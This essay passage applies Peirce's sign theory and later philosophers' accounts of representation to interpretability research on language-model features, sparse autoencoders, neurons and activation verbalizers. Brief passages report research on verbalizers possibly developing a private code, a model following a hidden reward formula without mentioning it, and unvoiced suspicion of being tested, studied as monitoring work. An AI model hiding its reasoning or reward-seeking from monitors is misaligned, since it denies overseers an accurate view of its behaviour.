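In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) claim more directly to have found symbols. They studied how Meta's Llama3-70B model works out abstract rules. For example, the next word in "cup tree cup, sun fish sun, key lamp" should be "key". The rule is ABA, and it applies to any words.

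Yang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads that each carry out one step. Heads in early layers convert the words to abstract variables according to how they relate to one another, so that "key" becomes an A and "lamp" a B. Heads in middle layers continue the pattern of variables and predict another A. Heads in late layers then look up which word A stood for this time and produce "key".

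A follow-up, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), found the first step in a separate model. The researchers copied activations between texts that followed different rules to see which heads carried information about a word's role and not just about the word. Three heads in the first layer had the predicted effect. They also compared the heads' outputs for different words. A head that encodes the role should give similar outputs for "key" and "sun" when both have the role A, and the results fit that pattern.

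These variables are symbols as computer scientists use the term, since the model applies rules to them whatever words they stand for. Peirce would probably have called them indices, as he did letters used in the same way. In his example, if A and B are married, C is their child and D is A's brother, then D is C's uncle. He compares these letters to relative pronouns such as "who" and "which". We need to understand only that like letters stand for the same thing, whatever their shapes, and he says this understanding acts as "a force carrying the attention" from one A back to the previous A. The late heads that Yang and colleagues describe do much the same when they look up the word that A stood for.

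A tag or variable picks out a particular item in the current text and a different one in the next, whereas the word "dog" stands for a kind of thing. In this it resembles the word "that", which Peirce classed as an index. In the pattern ABA, the repeated letter shows that the first and third words are the same, so by Peirce's account of algebra the whole pattern is an icon built from indices. How the model uses these indices does depend on habit.

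### Symbols that depend on other symbols

The anthropologist Terrence Deacon proposed a different strict standard for symbols in *The Symbolic Species* (1997). On Deacon's reading of Peirce, someone who has only learned to associate a word with an object uses the word as an index. The word becomes a symbol once its relations to other words determine how it can be used.

Deacon's main example is a pair of chimpanzees, Sherman and Austin, who learned to press keys marked with abstract shapes. Their trainers taught them to combine a sign for giving with signs for solid foods, and a sign for pouring with signs for drinks. It took a great deal of training to eliminate the wrong combinations. But when the trainers later introduced signs for new foods, the chimpanzees made few errors in combining them. Deacon concludes that they had moved from a list of associations to a system in which each sign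 had a place.

By this standard, the French feature is an index if all we know is that French text activates it. Word vectors are better candidates for symbols, because training places them according to how the words occur with other words. Researchers could test this by giving a model one sentence with an invented word, such as "A dax is a kind of fruit." If the activation for "dax" moved into the region for fruits, and the model then wrote that someone had peeled a dax, the word's place among other words would be guiding how the model used it.

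Relations among signs still don't connect the signs to anything else. Jha and colleagues' translator can match the cooking cluster in one model with the cooking cluster in another, but only someone who already knows what one of the models encodes can tell that the cluster is about cooking.

Santoro and colleagues set an even stricter standard. They hold that something is a symbol only for a particular interpreter, and describe Peirce's symbols as depending solely on an agreed link, which is narrower than his own definition. In their view, using symbols fully includes knowing that a meaning is conventional and being able to change it on purpose, as mathematicians did when they extended "number" to cover complex numbers. They therefore look for symbols in how a system behaves, and reject the idea that a certain type of internal representation is enough.

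On this account, how the French feature is classified depends on its interpreter. Researchers could agree tomorrow to call it "feature 12", and that label would be a convention by Lewis's standard too. Agreement can't change the direction along which the next layer reads French, although more training might.

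## Who reads a feature, and features that drive output

Peirce held that a sign needs an interpretant, a response to the sign, so a claim about what a feature stands for depends on whose response counts. That response could come from the network's later layers, the researchers who label features, or models that other researchers have trained to describe activations in words. Different readers may not take a feature as a sign of the same thing. For example, a researcher may label a feature "feature 12", while the next layer reads French along that feature's direction.

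### Whether a reader must be a mind

Peirce's example of a possible representamen without a mind is a sunflower. He required the parent's turning towards the sun to give the offspring its own turning "without further condition". A real sunflower doesn't meet this requirement, because its offspring turns in response to the sunlight falling on it and would do so even if the parent had never turned.

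A late layer in a network can likewise receive a feature without using it. Through the residual stream, the layer receives the French feature along with traces of the French words. If it works out the language again from those traces, its response does not depend on the feature. A researcher can test this by removing the feature, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged, and checking whether the late layer's response disappears.

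Peirce's full definition of a representamen also requires the interpretant to stand for the same object as the sign, to be able to produce a further interpretant, and to take the relation between the sign and its object as an object of its own. A later layer can meet the first two conditions, but the third is much harder. The gardener can meet it by thinking that mounds of this type mean moles, but a layer that responds to (0.8, 0.6) seems to contain nothing that stands for the fact that (0.8, 0.6) stands for French. Models may come closest when they report what a steering vector is about after a researcher has added it to their activations, which Jack Lindsey of Anthropic found they can sometimes do.

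Elsewhere Peirce writes that "intelligent consciousness must enter into the series" of interpretants, and that the sign is at least imperfect if the series ends. This requires a mind somewhere in the series, though not necessarily at the first step. He also says that something is a representamen once it can produce an interpretant, even if it never does. The French feature in a translation program could therefore be a representamen because a person could read the translation, even if nobody does. A later layer's response would be one step in the series leading to that person.

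### Later layers as readers

Not every response should count as a step, since switching off a feature might change a model's output only because the model works badly with an unusual activation. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) gives conditions that help separate the cases. Harding divides a network into an upstream part, which turns the input into an activation, and a downstream part, which turns the activation into an output. For a given task, a pattern of activations represents a property if the activations carry information about the property, the system uses that information to perform the task, and an activation could at least in principle misrepresent the property. Harding offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory rather than as a strict definition.

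Harding gives the example of BERT, an early language model, trained further to judge whether sentences are grammatical. If it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", a researcher might suggest that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. The researcher would be assuming that BERT has an activation that represents parts of speech, that later parts of the network use it, and that the activation misrepresented this word.

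Each assumption needs its own experiment. A probe can show whether the activation carries information about parts of speech. To test whether BERT uses that information, the researcher removes it, changes as little else as possible, and checks whether BERT's judgements get worse. To test for misrepresentation, the researcher changes the activation for "waltzes" from verb to noun. If BERT then accepts the sentence, the original activation probably misrepresented the word.

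For Harding, an activation is incorrect if it leads the downstream part to treat the input as having a property it lacks. Error therefore depends on how the downstream part, the reader, responds, as it also did in Peirce's account of indices. Suppressing the known-entity features when Claude 3.5 Haiku was about to invent a paper by Andrej Karpathy was a rough version of the experiment with "waltzes".

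Other philosophers of AI leave out the third condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. For example, BERT could classify "waltzes" correctly and still reject the sentence for some other reason. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which sets out when a model's internal states could count as beliefs, finds the condition redundant for its purposes. It already requires the states to be accurate, and if the model behaves worse when they become less accurate, it treats that as evidence that the model uses them.

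The condition is still useful for Peirce's classes because it distinguishes an activation that merely varies with French from one that the next layer can wrongly treat as French. Steering the toy layer produced this error with an English passage about a dog.

Whether Harding's conditions are met also depends on the task. A model may need its French feature to translate a passage but not to count the lines in it, so by these conditions the activations represent French only for translation. *Representation in large language models* accepts this task dependence for practical work but argues that a general account should avoid it. Peirce's definition also avoids it, because the feature can still produce the response while the model is counting lines.

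### Information, usability and use

Much of the disagreement about readers comes from fields that use "representation" for different things. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a collaboration between philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sort the uses into three levels. The last column applies them to the toy layer:

| Level | A state represents something if | The French feature qualifies if |
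|---|---|---|
| 1. Information | It carries information about the thing | Its activation varies with the amount of French |
| 2. Usable | The information matters to the system's goals, is in a format that later stages could use, or both | The language matters to the task, and a dot product can recover it |
| 3. Used | It also affects what the system does | Removing it changes the output |

Information can be relevant without being in a usable format. Signals leaving the retina carry information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain has to process them heavily before a simple reader could extract it. Information can also be easy to read but irrelevant to the current task. A rat in a maze may have an easily readable code for the texture of the walls, which doesn't help it find cheese but would become useful if it decided to climb out.

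Level 1 needs no reader, and it can't account for error. Baker and colleagues describe someone who puts on glasses that swap left and right and then reaches the wrong way for a cup. The person's visual states carry as much information about the cup as before, so a loss of information can't explain the mistake. Level 1 also doesn't determine what a state is about. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a bit of texture, and at this level it represents all of them.

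The levels match Peirce's terms only loosely. An index, like a Level 1 representation, carries information without a reader. But an index's object must really affect it, whereas Baker and colleagues note that at Level 1 a cause also represents its effects. Level 2 resembles Peirce's representamen, which only has to be capable of producing an interpretant. Level 3 requires an actual reader. Baker and colleagues don't rank the levels, since each suits different research, but a researcher who makes a Level 3 claim from Level 1 evidence hasn't shown that anything reads the feature.

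### Researchers as readers

A researcher who labels a feature meets the condition that later layers do not easily meet, because the label is a thought about what the feature stands for. Peirce wrote that a sign and its explanation "together make up another Sign". Neuronpedia has two labels for feature 17604, one about icons and one about the word "icon", so the same direction forms part of two such signs. Either could be useful to researchers even if GPT-2 uses the direction for something else or does not use it at all.

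Two studies from 2025 suggest that this risk is serious for sparse autoencoders. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Thomas Heap and colleagues took models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and replaced the trained weights with random numbers. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations, had a language model label the resulting features, and tested how well each label predicted which texts would activate its feature. In many settings the scores were similar for random and trained models. The random models' features can't be concepts learned from text, because those models were never trained.

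A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the vectors for two words are (1, 0) for "dog" and (0, 1) for "cat", and a layer has the random weights

W = [0.3, −1.2; 0.9, 0.4],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Without a ReLU, "dog" always produces (0.3, 0.9) and "cat" always produces (−1.2, 0.4). A sparse autoencoder can learn both directions, and a labeller who sees the texts will correctly write "the word 'dog'" for the first. The label is accurate, and the activation really is an index of the word. But no later layer has learned to do anything with it.

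Heap and colleagues found that features in random models tended to respond to particular tokens, while those in the later layers of trained models were more often abstract. The usual scores miss this difference. The result shows that a label's success at predicting activations is Level 1 evidence, and that researchers should run the same test on a random network for comparison. Because the trained models' features did differ, it doesn't show that every labelled feature is an artefact.

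The second study varied the sparse autoencoder instead of the model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only their random starting values. Each autoencoder had about 131,000 directions, but only about 30 percent of them (39,000) had a close match in the other autoencoder. Because the model and texts were identical, the remaining 92,000 or so depended at least partly on the autoencoder. Older autoencoders with a different rule for keeping activations sparse had a larger share of matching directions.

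One reply is that better training can make the dictionaries agree. Xiangchen Song and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025), reached an average similarity of 0.80 between matched directions on language-model activations, where 1 would mean identical dictionaries. The studies used different models and settings, and their measures differ so much that the figures need not conflict. If 30 percent of the directions matched perfectly and the other 70 percent had a similarity of 0.7, the average would be

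0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79,

although a strict standard would still count only 30 percent as shared.

Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one correct list of directions. They point out that biologists also describe living things at several levels, from organs to molecules, depending on what they want to explain. This is a fair defence of sparse autoencoders as tools, but it doesn't show which signs the model itself uses. Two different descriptions of a model can both be good even if the model uses none of the directions in them.

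### Looking at the network's own neurons

Some researchers now avoid the second network. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that the field gave up on single neurons too early. InceptionV1, the image model behind much of the early evidence for superposition, had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata attributes this to flaws in the model's design and to weak tools. With ordinary design improvements and the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

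*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion study of language models, finds that neurons are "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable". Many of the neurons seem to have several unrelated uses until researchers examine the circuits they belong to. The study also compares neurons with random directions, the kind of control needed in light of Heap's result.

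If these results hold up, the researcher no longer has to choose how to divide the network's activity into features. The network applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so neurons are parts of its computation whether or not anyone studies them, while a sparse autoencoder's directions depend on how someone trained it. The researcher still has to choose the words for each neuron's label, and a clear description can fit every text that activates the neuron even if the neuron has some other role for later layers.

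### Models that turn activations into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, introduced a reader that writes its own labels. The method starts with two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives one activation in place of a token and writes a few paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the reconstruction error.

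They measure success by the share of variation that the rebuilt activations account for:

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean, and their reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the share of variance explained is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The published versions reach 0.6 to 0.8.

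A person and the reconstructor both read the paragraphs, but only the reconstructor's response affects the error. The two copies could therefore settle on a private code, much as the sexton and Revere could have settled on either meaning for one lantern. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on ordinary summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and later penalise the verbalizer for straying too far. They also check for hidden codes by paraphrasing the paragraphs, shuffling their order or translating them into French before the reconstructor sees them. These changes make the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of what the reconstructor uses is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

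### Checking the translations

A readable paragraph can still be false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran five tests of the verbalizer on activations from texts where they knew some of what the activation should contain. Its paragraphs became more informative with training in all five, though some gains were small, such as a rise in accuracy from 83 to 86 percent on one test with Claude Opus 4.6.

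The paragraphs also contain many false claims about the text, and training doesn't reduce the rate. One paragraph, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. General themes are right more often than names and quotations, and a claim that recurs at neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim before reconstruction harms the result more on average than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether an individual claim is true.

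All of these checks compare the paragraph with the text or the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether it also fits what later layers do by steering a model with edited paragraphs. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the background instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The paragraphs for one token in the formula described a reward for even numbers, so the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activation at that token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change of the same kind. Since the edit contained no instruction to choose an odd number, the result suggests that later layers use the activation roughly as the paragraph describes it.

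The method also led to a finding that researchers could check independently. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. In one case the paragraphs described the user as a Russian speaker well before the message mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". These observations led them to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

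Some claims are harder to check because the verbalizer starts as a copy of the model. In one test, the model had been trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study of the biases in AI training. The verbalizer's output sometimes named the study, although the study never appeared in the text used to train it as a verbalizer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as a sign that the method recovers information stored in the model. But the verbalizer's own weights held the same information, so it could have produced the name from a less specific signal in the activation. A verbalizer for a later layer produced descriptions of individual biases but not the general idea behind them, which suggests that the output depends on the activation and not only on the verbalizer's weights.

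When a paragraph describes an unspoken belief, such as the model's suspicion that someone is testing it, there is no text to check it against. For each of 16 sets of tests, the researchers took 50 tokens from every transcript and counted the transcript if the paragraph for any of those tokens mentioned the suspicion. In 10 of the sets, more than 5 percent of transcripts counted, and in 7 of those sets the model never voiced the suspicion. Among 50 ordinary coding sessions, 2 counted, and both were about designing tests. Making test questions more realistic never raised the rate and often lowered it. These results are good evidence that the paragraphs track something related to the suspicion, but the percentages don't measure how strongly the model holds it.

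Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards safety work that can produce results within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only the output may miss more. Translating activations into text has proved tractable, and tools that do this are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use. Lindsey adds that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

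A paragraph about a Russian-speaking user fits Peirce's definition of an interpretant fairly well, because it is a further sign of what the activation seems to stand for, and a person can read it. However, the verbalizer reads the activation separately from the model's later layers, and only experiments like the one with rewards can show that the two readings agree.

### Features named for what they cause

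Later layers can treat activations alike even when the texts that produced them share only the next word. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" to the output both for a question about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. Someone who looked only at the inputs might call the neuron polysemantic, but it has the same effect on the output in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

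Researchers can look up such effects with the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each entry of an activation changes slightly. Suppose a small step along some direction raises the score for "John" by 0.5 in one text and 0.3 in another, and lowers it by 0.1 in a third. The lens averages these changes to about 0.23 and so associates the direction with "John". Because averages can hide differences between contexts and can include noisy ones, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, group similar activations, compute a table for each group, and mostly discard the groups that give poor results.

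In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues named some features in Claude 3.5 Haiku after their outputs. When the model completes a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, features for Texas become active, along with "say a capital" features and one for "say Austin". The "say Austin" feature is active before the word "Austin" appears and, if the model runs normally, helps to produce it.

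The gap between feature and word is longer in their study of rhyme. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it added a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they injected features for "green" instead, it wrote a different line that led up to "green". Across 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word in about 70 percent of trials. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, so the model may not always plan, or may do so in ways their tools missed.

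Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the experiment on Opus 4.6 with paragraphs instead of features. In the paragraph for the end of the first line, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", then steered the model with the difference between the two versions. This worked about half the time and gave lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse", though some of the others made little sense. It is weaker evidence of a plan than the changed lead-up to "green" in the earlier study, because the edited paragraph contained the word "mouse" and the steering might have made that word more likely everywhere.

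### A sign that comes before its object

If a "rabbit" feature at the end of the first line is a sign of the word that will end the second, it is not an index of that word under Peirce's 1903 definition, which requires the object to have affected the sign. The word doesn't exist yet, so it can't have affected the feature. Peirce's looser example of a low barometer as an index of coming rain fits a little better, but changing a barometer's reading doesn't cause rain, whereas activating the feature does cause the model to produce the word.

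An icon can have an object that doesn't exist yet. Peirce's example is an artist who draws a design for a statue to see whether the finished work will be beautiful. The design works because it resembles the planned statue. A single "rabbit" direction doesn't resemble the word "rabbit", and these experiments don't show that the model examines a likeness of the line before writing it.

The symbol fits best of the three. Peirce calls a symbol "a law, or regularity of the indefinite future", and the feature is connected to the coming word only by how later layers respond to it. If those layers had different weights, the same activation might lead to "habit" or to nothing. But treating the feature as a symbol of that word makes the word both the sign's object and the sign's effect on its reader. Peirce's theory needs these to be distinct, since otherwise a match would be a sign of the fire it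 lights.

In one of Peirce's examples, a driver shouts "Hi!" to make a pedestrian jump out of the way of a horse. Peirce classes the shout as an index insofar as it simply acts on the pedestrian's nerves. He says that its object is the pedestrian's situation "relative to the approaching horse", which is distinct from its effect, the jump. By analogy, the object of the "rabbit" feature would be the situation that calls for a rhyme, a first line that ends in "grab it". That line comes before the feature and helps to cause it, so the feature would be an ordinary index.

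This keeps the definition but leaves out the feature's effect on the output, which is what makes it interesting. The "rabbit" and "habit" features both respond to the same line, so they would have the same object, even though one leads the model to write "rabbit" and the other leads it to write "habit".

Peirce's comparison of an index to "Look out!" only partly fits a feature that drives output. He called the mood of such a sentence "imperative, or exclamatory", but "Look out!" directs attention to something already present. "End the line with 'rabbit'" is also imperative, but it is an instruction to produce something new. Peirce comes closer when he describes some indices as directions for what the hearer should do to get into connection with an object. His example is the Coast Survey's notices to sailors, which give bearings and the location of a rock or buoy, but the rock or buoy is already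 there when the notice is issued.

### Signs that describe and direct

In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995), the American philosopher Ruth Millikan argues that the simplest signs describe how things are and direct what to do about it, without separating the two. She named them after the animal with a head at each end in the Doctor Dolittle stories. A honeybee's dance shows where the nectar is and sends other bees there. A hen's food call signals that there is food and brings her chicks to eat it. An animal that has only a description needs a further step to decide what to do, but these signs don't require one.

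The meaning of such a sign depends on its reader, which Millikan calls its consumer. The description is whatever must be true for the consumer's response to succeed in the normal way, and the directive is what the consumer has the function of bringing about. If the bees fly to the right field but someone has mown it, they did as the dance directed, but the description was wrong. The directive can also fail when the description is right, as when the nectar is there but the bees get lost.

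The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a shopping list, from *Intention* (1957), helps to distinguish these failures. A shopper carries a list with "butter" on it, and a detective follows and writes down what goes into the basket. If the shopper buys margarine and the detective writes "butter", the detective's list is wrong and should be corrected. The shopper's list also has "butter" on it, but in that case the mistake is in what the shopper bought, not in the list.

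A planned rhyme has both directive and descriptive elements. The "rabbit" feature is directive because later layers use it to steer the line towards that word. The line completes the couplet only if "rabbit" rhymes with "grab it", so on Millikan's account the feature also has something like a descriptive content, namely that this word fits here. Known-entity features likewise both indicate that a name is familiar and switch off a refusal.

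In the experiment with "green", the injected feature had its intended effect, and the model built a line that ended in "green". But "green" doesn't rhyme with "grab it", so a researcher who checked only the feature's effect would record a success and miss that the word didn't suit the poem.

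## Other ways to sort representations

A feature for a planned word fits none of Peirce's three classes well, and a tag that links a name to a food fits at least two. Peirce also divided signs more finely, and later writers have sorted them by how people make them, by the structure of what they represent, or by how they acquired their function. Any of these schemes would improve on the three classes if it classified the hard cases without stretching its own definitions.

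### Peirce's ten classes

In his 1903 syllabus, Peirce classified every sign in three ways. The sign itself is a quality, a single thing or event, or a general type. It relates to its object as an icon, an index or a symbol. Its interpretant represents it as a sign of a possibility, a fact or a reason. Peirce called a sign of possibility a rheme, and described it as what remains of a proposition after someone erases a name. For example, "— is in French" is a rheme. He called a sign of fact, such as an ordinary proposition or a weathercock, a dicent, and a sign of a reason an argument.

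Three choices with three options each would give 27 classes, but Peirce allowed only ten. The options are numbered 1 for a quality, an icon or a possibility, 2 for a single thing, an index or a fact, and 3 for a general type, a symbol or a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the rule that the number cannot rise from one choice to the next. A quality allows only 1-1-1, a single thing allows 2-1-1, 2-2-1 and 2-2-2, and a general type allows the other six. For example, a quality cannot be an index, because redness is what it is whatever else happens, so no object can affect it. An icon cannot be a dicent, because a picture of a house is no evidence that the house exists.

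| Class | Type of sign | Peirce's example | Nearest case in a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-1-1 | Quality, icon, possibility | A feeling of red | None |
| 2-1-1 | Single thing, icon, possibility | An individual diagram | One recorded set of weekday activations |
| 2-2-1 | Single thing, index, possibility | A spontaneous cry | One use of an entity tag |
| 2-2-2 | Single thing, index, fact | A weathercock | One activation of the French feature |
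| 3-1-1 | General type, icon, possibility | A diagram, apart from any one copy | The curve of character counts |
| 3-2-1 | General type, index, possibility | The word "that" | An entity tag |
| 3-2-2 | General type, index, fact | A street cry | A known-entity feature |
| 3-3-1 | General type, symbol, possibility | A common noun | The dog direction, as later layers read it |
| 3-3-2 | General type, symbol, fact | A proposition | None |
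| 3-3-3 | General type, symbol, reason | An argument | None |

The finer labels help most with the difference between a description and a statement. Peirce thought that a dicent needs one part that describes and another that indicates what the description applies to, and that the way they combine must also matter. In a transformer, the French direction describes and the position in the text indicates what is described. The transformer combines them by producing an activation along that direction at that position. The direction alone, like "— is in French", is neither true nor false, but the activation at a position can be false, as when a later layer processes a steered English passage as French.

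Other parts of the scheme are harder to apply, because a researcher would have to find out whether a later layer treats an activation as a sign of a fact or only of a possibility. One test would be to check whether later layers respond differently to the same feature in "Ann is in Paris" and "Suppose Ann were in Paris". None of the ten classes is for instructions, so the feature for a planned rhyme still doesn't fit any of them. The scheme also doesn't remove the overlaps between icon, index and symbol. Peirce wrote that "it is seldom requisite to be very accurate" when assigning a sign to a class.

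Between 1906 and 1910 Peirce also distinguished a sign's immediate object, which is the object as the sign presents it, from its dynamic object, which is the object as it actually is. Someone who taps a half-full fuel tank can hear that it is not full, but not how much fuel it holds. "Not full" is the immediate object, and the actual level is the dynamic object. When Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper he did not write, the dynamic object of its known-answer features was arguably a familiar name, and the immediate object was a name the model had an answer about. This distinction describes the error but does not settle whether the features or their readers caused it.

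### Eco: sort the ways of making signs

Umberto Eco, in *A Theory of Semiotics* (1976), argued that listing types of sign was the wrong goal. He thought that "icon" covered several different phenomena, some of them largely conventional, and that making one sign often takes several kinds of work. He therefore classified the kinds of work: recognising an existing thing, such as a footprint, as a sign; holding up an object as a sample of its kind; producing another instance of a known type, such as a word; and inventing a new way to map content onto a material, as the first mapmakers did.

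Eco's classes distinguish two ways interpretability researchers use the same direction. When researchers find that the direction (0.8, 0.6) responds to French, they recognise a sign that training made, much as a hunter recognises a track. When they add it to an activation to steer the network, they produce another instance of a known type. This difference explains why researchers learn so little from successful steering about what normally activates a feature.

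He also distinguished signs whose form follows a ready-made pattern from signs whose form depends on how their content is organised. This suggests testing whether the positions of some representations can be used to predict the positions of others. Someone who knows where a model places the character counts 41 and 43 can predict roughly where it places 42, but knowing its directions for French and dogs would not let them predict its direction for sarcasm.

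Classifying the work of producing signs still gives two answers for an ordinary activation. When a French passage activates the French feature, the network produces another instance of a type, as a speaker does with a word. But the passage also causes the activation, so the activation is a symptom too, and Eco classed symptoms and other natural effects under recognition.

### Haugeland: sort by the structure of the content

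In *Representational Genera* (1991), John Haugeland classed natural languages, logical notations and programming languages as logical representations, and pictures, maps, scale models and many graphs as iconic ones. He then considered whether distributed representations, which spread each item over many units, are a third broad kind.

Peirce separates a map from a sentence by how each is tied to its object. Haugeland thought they differ in what they represent. Martin Roth's *Haugeland on Representational Genera* quotes Haugeland's example of the sentence "the Earth is round" and a silhouette of the Earth against a bright background. The sentence represents an object and a property, while the silhouette represents only a pattern of light and dark from some viewpoint. If the Earth were transparent, the sentence could still be true, but there would be no such silhouette.

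On this view, turning a picture into a sentence takes background knowledge, because the picture doesn't contain the sentence's content. If activations are not language-like, a verbalizer that translates them into text has to supply some of the objects and properties from its own knowledge. That could be one source of false details in the text, such as the Korean chronicle that was not in the original passage.

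Haugeland also distinguished recording from representing. A photograph of a written description records the words, and a reader may recover their meaning from it, but the photograph does not represent what the words describe. Similarly, if a probe can recover the word "icon" from an early activation, the activation may still only record the word.

His distinction is less helpful for features that preserve only one or two relations. One reader of Roth's post proposed a continuum from scale models through photographs, drawings, the London Underground map and graphs to sentences, with each step preserving less of the object's structure. The weekday ring would be near the graphs, since it preserves little more than the order of the days.

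Spreading a code over several neurons doesn't change its content. The toy layer's code for French is spread over two neurons, but rotating the layer and its reader together can put it on one neuron without changing any reading. The third kind is the most tempting one for neural networks, but if features do belong to it by Haugeland's criterion, something other than the spread must put them there.

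### Dretske: sort by where the job came from

Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) sorts representations by what gives them the function of indicating something. *The Nature of Consciousness*, an online survey, summarises his three types:

- **Conventional signs**, such as codes, have no power of their own to indicate anything. People give them their meaning.
- **Natural signs that people put to use**, such as gauges, really do vary with what they indicate, but people give them the job of indicating it.
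- **Natural systems of representation** get their indicating functions without anyone assigning them.

Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, use the example of a rat in a cage to explain how learning can do this. A state in the rat's brain already indicates that a light is on but does not yet make the rat press a lever. The rat then gets food only if it presses the lever while the light is on. The state gradually comes to cause the pressing, partly because it indicates that the light is on. At that point, according to Dretske, the state acquires the function of indicating the light.

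A state that has the function of indicating something can misrepresent. *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics* (Richardson, 1996) gives the example of a cat that has learned to run to its dish at the sound of food. The sound of marbles sets off the same state. If the state's function is to indicate food being poured, it misrepresents the marbles. Without a function, it would just indicate either sound.

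Training a network resembles training the rat in that later layers come to respond to the French direction as they do because activations along it varied with French. Features aren't gauges merely because engineers chose the training goal, since an experimenter chose the rat's reward too. The larger difference is that the rat's indicator existed before training began, whereas a network's feature forms during training, along with the layers that respond to it. A feature can also become a gauge afterwards if a company connects it to an alarm.

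On this approach, whether the known-answer features misfired on Karpathy depends on how the model was trained. If training rewarded the model for answering only when it had the right answer, the features' function is plausibly to indicate that it has one, and they misfired. If training rewarded it for answering about any familiar person, they worked correctly. The activations would look the same either way, so a researcher would have to examine the training data and rewards.

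Even the training record may not settle what a feature indicates. Richardson describes Dretske's example of ocean bacteria that use internal magnets to swim down, away from oxygen-rich surface water that would kill them. A bar magnet can lead them to the surface. The function of their magnetic sense might be to indicate magnetic north or to indicate safe water. Dretske's solution is to consider a creature that can detect the danger in several ways. If either light or magnetism is enough to make it flee, neither is necessary, so its inner state must indicate the dangerous water itself.

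By that reasoning, a feature that responds to snow, New Year's resolutions and the word "January" would indicate January. A critic can reply that it indicates "snow or resolutions or the word". Dretske answers that a learning creature keeps adding new cues to the list while the meaning stays the same. This answer is much weaker for most deployed language models because their weights are fixed once training ends, although a model can still pick up a new cue from the text it is given.

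### Ramsey: detectors do not earn the name

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey borrows Peirce's three classes and argues that only icons can serve as representations inside a mechanism. He describes symbols as purely conventional, so his conclusion doesn't directly address Peirce's broader class of symbols, which requires only a habit.

Ramsey's argument rests on what he calls the job description challenge. Anyone who says that an inner state is a representation has to explain what it does that makes it one. Ramsey compares failing to do this to calling an organ a pump but describing it only as absorbing a chemical, which is what a sponge does. He also separates this challenge from the question of what a state is about. A compass needle is about north because its position depends on north, but it works as a representation because a hiker uses it to find north. A network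 has no one inside it to use its states in this way.

Ramsey's main target is what he calls the receptor notion, which counts a state as representing whatever regularly causes it. Mikio Akagi's *Representation Re-construed* lists some of the usual examples, such as edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex and the prey detectors of Venus flytraps. Ramsey objects that, on this view, the firing pin of a gun would represent the state of the trigger, and rusting iron would represent water and oxygen.

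Adding Dretske's condition does not clearly exclude the firing pin. A gunmaker places the pin where it can set off the cartridge and connects it to the trigger so that the two move together. Similarly, a familiar name activates a known-entity feature, which switches off a refusal. A researcher can describe each step as cause and effect without using the word "represents".

Akagi agrees that it would be absurd to say firing pins represent triggers, but doubts that the receptor notion fairly describes how scientists use the word "represent". This is a reasonable defence of neuroscientists who combine several kinds of evidence, but a weaker defence of a feature label supported only by a list of texts that activate the feature.

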